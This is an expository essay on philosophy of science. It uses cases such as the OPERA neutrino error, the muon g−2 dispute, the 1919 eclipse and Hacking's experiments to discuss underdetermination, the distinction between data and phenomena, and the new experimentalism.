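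A neighbouring detector called LVD provided a check on this explanation. Muons from cosmic rays sometimes crossed both detectors, and physicists compared the times each recorded over several years. In 2008, OPERA's times had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds relative to LVD's, and they returned to normal after the team fixed the fibre. This comparison would have come out the same even if neutrinos could travel faster than light, so it did not depend on the theory under test. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, which was within the uncertainty. Four experiments at Gran Sasso timed new pulses in May 2012, and none found a difference from the speed of light.

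The evidence that the fibre was loose didn't come from relativity, but the physicists' confidence in relativity made them look hard for a fault. If the fault had cancelled out a real difference in speed, the neutrinos would have seemed to arrive on time, and probably nobody would have spent months checking the cables.

### The muon's magnetism

OPERA's critics correctly suspected the measurement. In a longer dispute over the muon, the measurement held up and the prediction changed. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet whose strength depends on a number called g. A simple theory makes g exactly 2, but short-lived particles that appear and vanish around the muon make g slightly larger. Physicists calculate the excess, (g − 2) ÷ 2, from the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles and forces. If undiscovered particles also exist, the measured excess should differ from this calculation.

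In 2020 the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group of theorists, published a predicted excess of 0.00116591810. The next year, physicists at Fermilab announced a new measurement. Combined with an older one from Brookhaven, it gave 0.00116592061. The two values differed by 4.2 times their combined uncertainty, and many physicists hoped they were seeing the effect of new particles.

The weakest part of the prediction was the contribution of particles made of quarks, which is very hard to calculate. The 2020 prediction took it from experiments that collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, and count the quark-containing particles that come out. Other theorists used supercomputers to calculate the contribution directly from the theory of quarks, approximating space and time by a grid of points. In 2021 one such group obtained a larger value, which would remove most of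 the gap. In 2023 CMD-3, a collider experiment in Novosibirsk, also pointed to a larger value and contradicted the earlier collider experiments.

In May 2025 the Theory Initiative replaced the collider data with the grid calculations, which raised its prediction to 0.00116592033. A week later Fermilab published its final measurement, which brought the experimental average to 0.001165920715. The gap between prediction and measurement was now about 0.6 times the combined uncertainty. Since 2021 the prediction had moved more than twenty times as far as the measured value. Little of the better agreement came from the new prediction's larger uncertainty, because even with the 2020 uncertainty the gap would have been smaller than the combined uncertainty.

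Because the old prediction disagreed with experiment, people might suspect that the theorists had looked for a calculation that agreed. Several of the groups guarded against this by blinding their analysis, hiding their final value from themselves until they had settled their methods. Fermilab's physicists also blinded their measurement, by concealing the exact frequency of a clock. Chadwick took a similar precaution when he kept the people counting in Vienna from knowing what result to expect.

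The Theory Initiative left collider data out of its new prediction because the experiments contradicted one another and nobody could explain why. It hadn't shown that the older experiments were wrong. The final measurement differs from the 2020 Standard Model prediction by almost six times the combined uncertainty. Replacing that prediction therefore weakened the case for new particles before anyone had found the mistake that had made the case look strong.

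## Could other theories fit the evidence equally well?

The Standard Model's latest prediction for the muon agrees with experiment, but this doesn't show that the Standard Model is true, because a different theory might predict the same number. Philosophers call it contrastive underdetermination when the evidence supports two or more incompatible theories equally well. This problem differs from deciding what to blame for a failed prediction, because it can arise even when every prediction succeeds.

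The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example. Someone has spent $10 on a mixture of apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Only four combinations are possible, so they are easy to list, but scientists can rarely list every theory that fits their evidence.

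They certainly can't list every formula. Suppose someone measures y at x = 1, 2 and 3 and gets 1, 2 and 3. The formula y = x fits these results, and so does

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any value of c, because the added term is zero at all three points. A fourth measurement at x = 4 would fix c, but someone could then add a term that is zero at all four points. The encyclopedia warns against making too much of this. Scientists seldom choose theories by drawing curves through points, so the mathematics doesn't show that most theories have serious rivals.

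### Permanent and temporary ties

Two theories are empirically equivalent if they make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe, so no evidence could ever decide between them. Carrier's *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* describes an ancient example. The sun takes about a week longer to get from the spring equinox to the autumn equinox than to get back, but Greek astronomers believed that heavenly bodies move in circles at a constant speed. Around 200 BC, Apollonius of Perge showed that two arrangements would explain the difference. The sun might move steadily round a large circle whose centre is a short distance from the earth. Or it might move round a small circle that is itself carried round a large circle centred on the earth.

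In the first arrangement, a short arrow runs from the earth to the centre of the large circle, and a long arrow runs from there to the sun. In the second, the long arrow runs from the earth to the centre of the small circle, and the short arrow runs from there to the sun. If the short arrow always has the same length and direction in both, the two arrangements put the sun in the same place every day of the year. The theories differed only in their account of the invisible spheres that carried the sun.

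Quantum mechanics is a modern example. The theory gives the probability of each possible result of a measurement, but physicists disagree about what happens during the measurement. On one account, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. On another, there is only the wave, and every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. In *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination* (2025), Boge considers the rival quantum accounts the only interesting candidate in real science for theories that evidence can never decide between, and a tentative one, because some of the accounts might turn out to make different predictions.

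Even a permanent tie between two theories leaves much settled. *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* argues that theories with all the same observable consequences must also agree on many theoretical claims. Both these quantum accounts, for example, use the same equation for the wave.

Temporary ties are much more common. Theories are temporarily tied when the evidence so far supports them equally, but they make different predictions that nobody has checked yet. *Underdetermination in Science* takes the example of cholera from the philosopher Dana Tulodziecki. Cholera didn't spread the way some other contagious diseases did, so many doctors doubted it was contagious. Some thought people caught it by breathing air from rotting matter, and others thought people inherited it. Tulodziecki argues that scientists could not decide between these theories from the data alone before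 they discovered the bacterium.

The theories had stopped fitting the evidence equally well even before then. In 1854 the English doctor John Snow compared London houses served by one water company with houses served by another. The cholera death rate was more than eight times as high in the houses whose water came from a stretch of the Thames polluted with sewage. Many doctors still weren't persuaded.

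### Does every theory have an equivalent rival?

Philosophers have devised recipes for turning any theory into a rival that fits the evidence equally well. One is to suppose that the world obeys the theory when someone is looking and some other law when nobody is. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025), points out that such recipes work just as well against the belief that a table is still there when everyone leaves the room, so they don't reveal a special weakness in science. Rivals that scientists would take seriously do threaten science in particular, but nobody can guarantee that every theory has one.

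In 1980, Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who thinks science should aim only to get observable things right, used an example from Newton. Newton's laws predict the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting through absolute space at a constant velocity. Each possible velocity gives a different theory, and Newton knew that no one could tell which was correct from the motions within the universe. But a physicist can decline to say how fast the universe is drifting and keep the rest of Newton's theory.

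In 1991 Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that philosophers had worried too much about empirical equivalence. Scientists revise their auxiliary assumptions and invent new instruments, so theories that are equivalent today may not be equivalent later. Newton's mechanics, for example, offers no way to detect velocity through absolute space. But if the ether was at rest in absolute space, Michelson's search for the earth's motion through the ether was also a search for this velocity. Michelson found no such motion, but an experiment could now address the question.

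Defenders of underdetermination reply that a theory's equivalent rival can change over time, as long as there always is one. That is true, but it requires a steady supply of rivals, and nearly all the convincing examples come from highly mathematical physics.

Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with the same observable consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them. The hypothesis that coffee cures colds predicts that someone with a cold will recover after drinking coffee for several days. Such a recovery hardly supports the hypothesis, because colds clear up anyway. Evidence can also support a claim that doesn't predict it. If a broad theory implies two hypotheses, evidence for one supports the broad theory, which in turn supports the other. In their historical example, Brownian motion supported statistical mechanics, and through it the atomic theory, although the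 atomic theory did not imply the motion.

Samir Okasha objected in 1997 that this reasoning relies on two incompatible principles: that evidence for a consequence of a theory supports the theory, and that evidence for a theory supports everything the theory implies. Together, they would allow any fact to support any claim. Wet grass would support the theory that the grass is wet and the moon is made of cheese, and therefore the claim that the moon is made of cheese. Scientists rely on indirect support, often sensibly, but Laudan and Leplin need a further rule for when evidence for a whole theory supports a particular part of it.

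### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on underdetermination, thinks that a temporary tie between theories is as good a reason for doubt as a permanent one, if another tie always follows it. He admits that today's best theories have much better support than any rival scientists have proposed, but he worries about "unconceived alternatives", theories nobody has thought of that fit today's evidence equally well.

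Stanford's evidence comes from history. Mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to Einstein, and Stanford argues that the evidence available while each earlier theory was dominant also strongly supported the later ones. Scientists had failed to think of the later theories, rather than considering and rejecting them. Stanford finds the same pattern in old theories of heredity and reproduction, and infers that scientists are probably still missing alternatives.

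Philip Kitcher and others reply that nobody should suspend belief in a theory until someone produces an actual rival. This is sensible advice for a working scientist, but it doesn't answer Stanford's argument that past scientists would have followed the same advice and been wrong.

The main reply, from the philosopher Stathis Psillos and others, is that scientists kept the parts of old theories that made them successful. For example, Maxwell's equations reappear in quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of electricity and magnetism, although physicists no longer think of the fields as Maxwell did. If so, earlier scientists had found part of the later theory even though they failed to imagine it. This reply supports believing some of a theory, but the right parts are much easier to identify in hindsight. A physicist in 1880 would have needed to know which parts of Maxwell's theory to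 believe, and as Boge points out, it is very hard to define in general which parts of a theory were essential to its success.

### Simplicity, scope and unity

Scientists often prefer one theory even when the evidence doesn't favour it. Carrier suggests these choices reveal which qualities scientists value in a theory besides agreement with the evidence. Philosophers call such qualities theoretical virtues, and they include simplicity, scope (how many kinds of phenomena a theory covers) and unity (how far it explains them by the same principles). Many philosophers think theories with these virtues are more likely to be true. Van Fraassen thinks the virtues are reasons to use a theory but not to believe it.

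Tulodziecki argues that the virtues would not settle most real disputes even if they were signs of truth, because serious rivals all have some of them. Tulodziecki adds that even "everything is caused by fairies" is simple and unifying. For much of the twentieth century, geologists disagreed about continental drift, the theory that the continents had moved. It explained why similar fossils and rocks occur on different continents and made sense of the magnetism preserved in old rocks. Its opponents said it conflicted with seismology and the theory of glaciation. It also raised many new questions but could at first answer hardly any of them, while geologists who thought the continents were fixed made progress on specialist puzzles. Nobody had a way to weigh these advantages against one another.

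On Tulodziecki's account, a virtue contributes to knowledge when it helps scientists achieve one of their goals in acquiring knowledge, and truth is only one such goal. Whether it helps depends on which problems scientists are trying to solve and which rival theories are available. So a virtue can be more than a convenience even if it isn't a sign that a theory is true. This is a plausible account of how scientists use the virtues, but they can't use it to decide whether to believe the theory they prefer.

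Virtues such as simplicity and scope do seem to be evidence of truth in some cases. A theory with fewer adjustable quantities gains more support from a successful prediction, as Newton's did from the discovery of Neptune. A theory with wide scope gives scientists more chances to find it wrong. In both cases, the evidence comes from successful predictions, and simplicity or scope adds little without them. Ptolemy chose the single off-centre circle for the sun because it needed one motion where the other arrangement needed two. That made the sun's position easier to think about, but it was no evidence that the sun goes round the earth.

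### Can evidence raise belief in the parts of a theory?

Boge uses rival theories to argue that evidence can do little to justify belief in ambitious theories. The argument begins with a form of holism, the view that evidence can support the parts of a general theory only by supporting the whole. A part is any substantial claim that the theory implies. Maxwell's theory, for example, implies that fields of a certain mathematical kind exist and that they are related to electric currents in a particular way. A physicist can test the whole theory by measuring the magnetic field near a wire. But the bare claim that the fields exist doesn't predict any reading, and neither do the equations until someone specifies what they describe.

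Boge then relies on a fact about probability. If a theory T implies a claim C, then C is true whenever T is, so for any evidence E,

P(T given E) ≤ P(C given E).

Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 0.3 probability that Maxwell's fields exist. If the evidence doesn't change that figure, it can't raise the probability of Maxwell's theory above 0.3. Evidence therefore has to support the parts of a theory along with the whole.

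Boge's next premise is that evidence for a theory can't support one of its parts if it gives at least as much support to a rival theory without that part. The remaining premise is that such rivals usually exist. Boge supports it with Stanford's history and with cases in which scientists misread their evidence. In the eighteenth century, John Needham and the Comte de Buffon saw specks moving in gravy they had boiled and sealed, and took them for living things that had arisen spontaneously. They had better microscopes than their opponents, but what they saw is now thought to have been Brownian motion. If all the premises are true, evidence usually can't make an ambitious theory more probable than its least believable part was before the evidence came in.

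The premise about when evidence supports a part is the most open to dispute, and Boge calls it "a substantial assumption". Suppose a detective has ten equally likely suspects, and a footprint rules out everyone except the cook and the gardener. The footprint fits both equally well, but it raises the probability that the cook is guilty from 0.1 to 0.5.

The same can happen to part of a scientific theory:

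| | Before the measurements | After the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell's theory | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Other theories with the same fields | 0.2 | 0 |
| A rival without those fields | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All other theories | 0.6 | 0 |

In this example, the measurements fit Maxwell's theory and the rival perfectly and rule out everything else. The probability that the fields exist rises from 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to 0.5, even though the evidence supports the rival just as strongly. Boge doesn't count every rise in probability as confirmation, and could say that this one doesn't confirm that the fields exist. But the limit was supposed to apply to the theory's probability, which now exceeds it.

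Still, as long as the rival is as probable as Maxwell's theory, neither can have a probability above 0.5, however many more measurements fit them both.

### Ranking an incomplete list

Scientists can compare two theories without knowing what other theories there are. By Bayes' theorem, a result multiplies the odds between two theories by

P(result if the first is true) ÷ P(result if the second is true).

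If one theory made a result twenty times as probable as another did, the result multiplies the odds favoring the first over the second by twenty, and no theory proposed later changes that factor. But the probability that the first theory is true also depends on rivals that no one has proposed yet.

An experiment can rank existing theories without showing that they are the only possible ones. Foucault's experiment ranked the wave theory of light above Newton's particle theory, but it could not rank either against the modern theory of photons, which no one had thought of yet.

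Scientists may have other evidence about whether a list is complete. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argued in 2015 that a theory gains support when scientists look for an alternative and find none. Boge suspects that a failed search only makes the theory more worth pursuing. It does seem to be some evidence that the theory is true, because a search is more likely to fail if there is nothing to find, but it may not be strong evidence. Physicists went more than two hundred years without a serious alternative to Newton's theory of gravity before Einstein found one.

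## Do theories answer to data or to phenomena?

Before scientists can rank two theories by how well each predicts a result, they have to decide what the result is. A theory of metals might predict the temperature at which lead melts, but it won't predict an individual thermometer reading. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward 1988) uses this example to distinguish data from phenomena. Data are the individual records that an experiment produces, such as thermometer readings, photographs or test scores. A phenomenon is a stable, repeatable feature of the world that scientists infer from data, such as lead's melting point of about 327.5 °C.

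The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the melting point of lead as an example of a law about observable things. Bogen and Woodward replied that nobody observes that melting point. In one standard method, a chemist puts powdered lead in a thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, and takes a reading when the tube changes colour. The reading depends on the melting point, but also on the lead's purity, its distance from the sensor, and how quickly the chemist notices the change.

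Suppose the chemist does this five times and gets 327.1, 327.9, 327.4, 327.8 and 327.3. The average is 327.5, which isn't any of the readings. It is a good estimate of the melting point if the errors come from many small, independent causes that are as likely to raise a reading as to lower it. The chemist can also work out roughly how good the estimate is. The readings have a standard deviation of about 0.34, and the standard error of their average is

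0.34 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.15.

Taking four times as many readings would roughly halve the uncertainty in the average. A theory of metals should explain why lead melts near 327.5 °C. To explain why the third reading was 327.4 °C, the theory would also have to cover the sensor and the chemist's eyesight.

### From readings to a melting point

Scientists first have to separate signal from noise. When the physiologist Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerves, his equipment also picked up vibrations from his teacher, A. V. Hill, walking heavily up and down the stairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scientists sometimes need a theory of the noise itself. Light reaches a detector in separate photons, so a count that averages 10,000 will typically vary by about √10,000, or 100, which is 1%. Collecting a million photons reduces the variation to 0.1%. Cooling the detector reduces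 the noise that heat produces in the circuit, but it doesn't reduce this variation.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that always go the same way. If the gap beside the tube makes every reading 0.4 degrees too low, the average of a thousand readings will also be 0.4 degrees too low, so the chemist has to find the gap and correct for it. The chemist may also have to discard some readings, for example if someone knocked the tube. The chemist calculates an average only after these steps, and another chemist with the same readings might have made different choices.

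All these steps rely on assumptions, but those assumptions need not include a theory about why lead melts at 327.5 °C. The chemist can check the readings by changing the sensor, buying purer lead or asking a colleague to repeat the work. Bogen and Woodward's main argument is that scientists can often show that data are reliable in this way, without being able to explain the data in detail. If so, a melting point can be independent of the theory under test, even though it is not theory-free.

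The same applies to the discovery of neutral currents, events in which a neutrino interacts with matter and remains a neutrino. In 1973, physicists at CERN had about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks, of which roughly 100 seemed to show such events. Stray neutrons could produce similar tracks, but neutrons don't travel far through the detector's liquid, so their tracks should become rarer further in. The physicists could estimate the number of these tracks from what they already knew about neutrons, without assuming the theory that predicted neutral currents. An American laboratory also found the phenomenon in very different data, the patterns of discharge in electronic detectors. In a crucial run, 8 of about 330 records seemed to show it.

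### The eclipse of 1919

Einstein's general relativity predicts that starlight passing the edge of the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and 1.75 arcseconds is the apparent width of a small coin about 2.4 kilometres away.) If light has weight but Newton's law of gravity is correct, the bending should be half as much, 0.87 arcseconds. Astronomers could test these predictions by photographing the stars around the sun during a total eclipse and comparing their positions with those in photographs of the same stars taken at night.

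Two British expeditions tried this on 29 May 1919. One took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil, and the other, led by Arthur Eddington, took one to the island of Príncipe off West Africa. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920) reported the results below in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*. The uncertainties are standard deviations, as converted by Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020) in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*.

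| Telescope | Usable photographs | Bending at the sun's edge, in arcseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 |
| Príncipe, astrographic | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 0.93 or 1.52, with no stated uncertainty |

The first result is 1.3 standard deviations from Einstein's prediction and more than 6 from the Newtonian one. The second fits Einstein's prediction better but doesn't rule out the Newtonian one. The astronomers gave little weight to the third, whose main figure of 0.93 was close to the Newtonian prediction.

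Their reason was that the photographs were out of focus. The telescope had been in focus two nights before the eclipse, and it was in focus again in July without adjustment. The astronomers attributed this to the sun heating its mirror unevenly, but they couldn't tell whether the heat had only blurred the image or had also changed its scale. A larger scale can look like bending because it also moves stars outwards. Bending is greatest for stars near the sun, while enlargement is greatest for stars far from the centre of the photograph, but the two effects are hard to separate when the images are blurred.

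The measurements from these photographs came down to one equation,

a + 0.24e = 0.0435,

where a is the bending at a fixed distance from the sun and e is the change of scale, both in turns of the measuring screw. The photographs themselves suggested that e was 0.082. That makes a about 0.024, which corresponds to 0.93 arcseconds at the sun's edge. If the heat had not changed the scale, e would be only 0.020, from the effects of the atmosphere and the earth's motion. Then a would be about 0.039, which corresponds to 1.52 arcseconds. So the same data gave a phenomenon close to Newton's prediction or one fairly close to Einstein's, depending on what had happened to a mirror.

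In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the astronomers had no good reason to keep the Príncipe photographs and reject these, and accused Eddington, who already believed general relativity, of bias. Daniel Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, replied that Eddington didn't make the decision. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, was in charge of analysing the Sobral photographs at Greenwich, and he doubted Einstein's theory. Dyson's first draft averaged the two Sobral results, which gave 1.83, very close to Einstein's value. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to improve the agreement by including a result that disagreed.

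The observers in Brazil had also recorded their doubts before anyone measured the bending. They developed four of the photographs at 3 a.m. on 30 May and examined them once they were dry. In their notes they described the change of focus and added, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." This is good evidence that the reason for distrusting the photographs didn't come from either theory of gravity. It is weaker evidence that the weight given to them was also independent of the theories, because Dyson decided that after seeing the results.

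Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody identify a mistake in Earman and Glymour's 1980 criticism, which treated the rejected photographs as about as accurate as those from Príncipe because their error figures were 0.48 and 0.45. The 0.48 covered only the scatter among the individual results, which at Príncipe was 0.22. The Príncipe figure of 0.45 also allowed for errors that all the results there might share. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found that the standard ways of combining the results give a value slightly above Einstein's even when the rejected photographs are included.

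That conclusion depends on how uncertain the rejected result was. If its uncertainty was 0.48, weighting each result by the inverse square of its uncertainty gives a combined value of about 1.82. But if the errors in the blurred photographs had been purely random, averaging the 18 results from them would have reduced the uncertainty to about 0.11, and the combined value would be about 1.24, between the two predictions. The case for Einstein therefore depended on the judgment that these photographs shared an error that averaging could not remove.

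Later work supports that judgment. In 1979, astronomers remeasured the blurred photographs with modern methods and got 1.55 ± 0.34. Einstein's value is well within that uncertainty, and Newton's is two standard deviations away. Kennefick argues in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* (Physics Today) that this appears to vindicate the original treatment. Astronomers also confirmed the bending at an eclipse in Australia in 1922. According to the physicist Clifford Will, quoted in *Did Researchers Cook Data from the First Test of General Relativity?* (Scientific American), nobody really settled the matter until the 1960s, with measurements of quasars, which are very bright, distant objects.

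### Millikan's missing drop

Robert Millikan left out data without publishing a reason. In his experiment, he watched tiny oil drops between two metal plates. He worked out a drop's weight from how fast it fell, and its charge from how it moved when he switched on an electric field. He believed that every charge is a whole number of identical units, and he wanted to measure the unit.

On 16 April 1912, Robert Millikan recorded the second oil drop of the day, was satisfied that the apparatus was working, and wrote "Publish" beside the data. He then calculated the unit of charge from the drop. The result disagreed with his values from other good sessions, and he wrote "Won't work". He never published the drop or explained why he had left it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes the case from the philosopher and historian Allan Franklin, argues that scientists who exclude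 data need a reason other than its disagreement with what they expected.

Woodward pointed out in a 2011 defence of the distinction between data and phenomena that the experiment could still have contradicted Millikan. If drops could carry any amount of charge, their charges would have been spread out, with some at, say, 4.3 units and others at 6.8, and no single unit would have fitted them all.

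This is true of the apparatus, but an experimenter can undo it by choosing which drops to keep. If charges were spread evenly and someone kept only the drops within a tenth of a unit of a whole number, about one drop in five would remain, and they would seem to show that charge comes in units. Millikan's selection had nothing like this effect. Franklin found from the notebooks that the omitted drops would have made little difference to the value of the unit. But Millikan's readers could not have known that, whereas Dyson and his colleagues published the result they distrusted, along with their measurements and reasons.

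### Do investigators choose the phenomena?

The philosopher James McAllister objected in 1997 that any set of data contains many patterns. An investigator can describe the same data as one pattern plus some noise, or as another pattern plus a different amount of noise. McAllister concluded that investigators choose which patterns to call phenomena, and that phenomena therefore depend on theory.

The five readings for lead show how this could happen. They might reflect a constant value of 327.5 with some scatter. But they go low, high, low, high, low, so they might instead reflect a value that alternates between about 327.3 and 327.9, with much less scatter. The second description fits the readings better, and they don't rule it out.

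The chemist can test them, though, instead of choosing by preference. If the alternation is real, it should continue in the next twenty readings. If it does, the chemist can look for a cause, such as two people taking turns to watch the tube, and see whether the alternation stops when only one of them watches. Bogen and Woodward had already said in 1988 that a phenomenon should show up under different procedures, and that scientists rightly suspect one that appears in only a single, very specialised body of data. Woodward later added, in defending the view, that inferring a phenomenon from data takes further assumptions about what caused the data, and that these assumptions are factual claims which can be wrong. McAllister is right that data don't pick out a phenomenon by themselves, but it doesn't follow that investigators simply decide what the phenomenon is.

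Schindler, in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction*, raises the more serious objection that scientists sometimes rely on the theory under test to decide whether data are reliable. One of his examples is neutral currents. Physicists had noticed events without muons in the 1960s and blamed them on neutrons. They took such events more seriously once a promising theory predicted them. His other example is the magnetism of the sea floor. He argues that geologists ignored data that seemed irrelevant from their theoretical point of view. The data contained a striped pattern that later became important evidence that the sea floor spreads.

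Woodward can accept much of this. A theory may give scientists a reason to look for a phenomenon, or to re-examine data they had dismissed, and the data may still contradict the theory. The physicists at CERN could have found that neutrons accounted for all their events. Schindler's objection is stronger when scientists can tell good data from bad only by relying on the theory under test, because their result is then not independent of that theory. Bogen and Woodward show that scientists can often avoid this, but not that they always can.

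### Data that travel

Bogen and Woodward thought that data are specific to the experiment that produced them, and that only phenomena occur in other settings. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli, who has mostly studied biology, disagrees. She argues that data can be useful in new settings if researchers, archivists and database curators prepare them carefully.

For example, astronomers could remeasure the Sobral photographs of the 1919 eclipse sixty years later because an archive had kept them. The Príncipe photographs are lost, but Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody could still redo Eddington's calculation from the star positions printed in 1920.

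Data usually change as people prepare them for use. Alisa Bokulich, another philosopher, distinguished seven ways in which scientists combine data with models:

| Process | What scientists do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Turn a recorded quantity into the one they want | Calculating the depth of rock from the time an echo takes to return |
| Correction | Remove known errors | Subtracting background noise |
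| Interpolation | Fill in missing values | Estimating the temperature between two weather stations |
| Scaling | Adapt data to another scale of space, time or energy | Estimating rainfall in one valley from a regional average |
| Fusion | Merge data from different sources | Combining ice cores, tree rings and ships' logs into one climate record |
| Assimilation | Blend measurements with a model's estimates | Working out the current state of the atmosphere for a weather forecast |
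| Synthetic data | Simulate data | Testing software on data whose properties are already known |

Even the nurse's thermometer reading involves conversion.

Assimilation mixes theory and measurement most thoroughly. Suppose a weather model puts the temperature somewhere at 20 °C, with an uncertainty of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 23 °C, with an uncertainty of 1 degree. The thermometer's figure gets four times the weight, because its uncertainty is half as large, so the blended estimate is

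(20 + 4 × 23) ÷ 5 = 22.4 °C.

This is probably closer to the truth than either figure alone. But anyone who used it to test the model would find an error of 2.4 degrees, instead of the 3 degrees they would find using the thermometer alone. Bokulich warns that combining data with models can introduce false features or make a test circular.

Synthetic data can help scientists find such problems. The chemist could invent readings for a metal that melts at exactly 300 °C, add realistic noise and a few bad readings, and apply the same corrections and exclusions as for lead. If the result is 302 °C, something is wrong with the processing, and the chemist can discover this without knowing why any metal melts.

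## Do experiments have a life apart from theory?

A chemist can measure the melting point of lead, and catch mistakes in the processing, without any theory of why lead melts. In the 1980s some philosophers and historians began to ask how much of science works like this, in a movement that became known as the new experimentalism. Its slogan, that experimentation "has a life of its own", comes from *Representing and Intervening* (1983) by the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking.

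Hacking meant that experimenters often have aims other than testing a theory, such as measuring something, improving an instrument or producing an effect nobody has seen before. He also meant that they can have good reasons to trust a result without a theory of what they are studying. He didn't mean that they have no theories, and he thought there was no general answer to whether theory or experiment comes first.

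In the chapter *Experiment*, Hacking (1983) complained that philosophers constantly discuss theories and say almost nothing about experiment. Popper, for instance, had held that theory dominates an experimenter's work from beginning to end. Kuhn and Feyerabend rejected the logical empiricists' neutral observations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) points out that both sides cared only about the finished observation report, not how anyone had produced it. Hacking probably overstated his complaint. Duhem wrote at length about laboratory work as early as 1906, and Simons and Vagelli's *Were experiments ever neglected?* examines whether the philosophy of experiment began in the 1980s.

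### Heat beyond the red

One of Hacking's examples is the discovery of radiant heat. The astronomer William Herschel, in *Investigation of the Powers of the Prismatic Colours* (1800), described trying out coloured glasses for looking at the sun through large telescopes. With some he felt heat but saw little light, and with others he saw plenty of light but felt hardly any heat. He wondered whether some colours heat things more than others, so he split sunlight with a prism and let one colour at a time fall on a thermometer, with two more in the shade beside it. In about ten minutes the exposed thermometer rose an average of 6⅞ degrees Fahrenheit in red light, 3¼ in green and 2 in violet.

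A few weeks later, in *Experiments on the Refrangibility of the Invisible Rays of the Sun*, Herschel reported moving the thermometer past the red end of the spectrum, where he could see no light. It rose 6½ degrees at half an inch beyond the red, 5¼ at one inch and 3⅛ at an inch and a half. An inch beyond the violet end, he found no heating that he could distinguish from the effect of draughts in the room. He then took new readings to find the hottest place, but didn't compare them with the earlier ones because the sun was now stronger. The thermometer rose 7 degrees in full red light and 9 degrees just outside it.

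Herschel also checked for ordinary mistakes. The room cooled by 1¼ degrees during the first trial, so he measured the rise against the shaded thermometers rather than the starting temperature. He then swapped the thermometers, and the replacement rose by only 2¾ degrees, but he already knew that it rose about half as much as the other one in red light.

In 1997 the historian Friedrich Steinle and the philosopher Richard Burian both used the term "exploratory experimentation" for work of this kind. Experimenters explore when they have no developed theory that predicts the outcome, and they vary the conditions systematically to find which ones matter. Herschel varied the colour, the thermometer, the distance from the red and which end of the spectrum he tested, and kept everything else as steady as the weather allowed. He arrived at the rule that heating increases from violet to red and is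 greatest somewhere beyond the red.

He relied on some theory, assuming that a prism sorts sunlight by how much it bends and that mercury rises when it gets warmer. But he had no theory of radiant heat from which to predict where the hottest place would be.

Herschel at first suggested that light and radiant heat were the same. Later that year he argued that they were different, because a piece of red glass let red light through but stopped about 69% of the heat from the same part of the spectrum. His earlier view was closer to the modern one, since what he called radiant heat is now called infrared light (Redmond, 2024). The heating beyond the red still needed to be explained under either view.

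Hacking also mentions Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who in 1964 picked up a faint radio hiss from every part of the sky. They suspected a fault in their antenna, and cleaned pigeon droppings out of it, before they learned from other physicists that the hiss might be radiation left over from the early universe. Theorists had predicted such radiation in 1948, but Penzias and Wilson didn't know about the prediction.

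### Dots in blood cells

An effect can also last because nobody has noticed a mistake, so experimenters need some way to tell real effects from artifacts. In *Microscopes*, Hacking gives the example of blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. Under an electron microscope, platelets appear to contain small dots called dense bodies. These might have been part of the platelet, or the microscope might have produced them.

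Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. He photographed the same squares with an electron microscope and then with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light given off by a stain. Dots appeared in the same places in both sets of pictures. The two microscopes rely on almost completely unrelated physics, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both had produced the same false pattern. Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts. After five minutes with the photographs, he was convinced he was wrong, although he still didn't know what the dots were.

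Someone could object that the argument still relies on theory, because physicists need a theory of light and electrons to know that the microscopes work differently. Hacking answers that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. Until the German physicist Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 that microscopes depend on diffraction, users had the wrong theory of their instruments. When the theory changed, they still believed much of what they had seen.

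Their continued belief isn't strong evidence that they were right. In the 1860s, microscopists were still debating whether the globules they saw in living tissue were real, and the globules turned out to be artifacts. The matching photographs are much better evidence, and so is a microscopist's ability to interfere with a specimen, for instance by injecting fluid into part of a cell and watching it come out of the needle.

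### Spraying electrons

Nobody can look at an electron even in this way. Hacking argued in *Experimentation and scientific realism*, the last chapter of his book, that the best evidence that such things are real comes from using them as tools to investigate something else. Smith (2008) retells how Hacking came to this view. A friend who was changing the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium, a metal, told Hacking that he sprayed it with positrons to raise the charge or electrons to lower it. Hacking decided that "if you can spray them then they are real".

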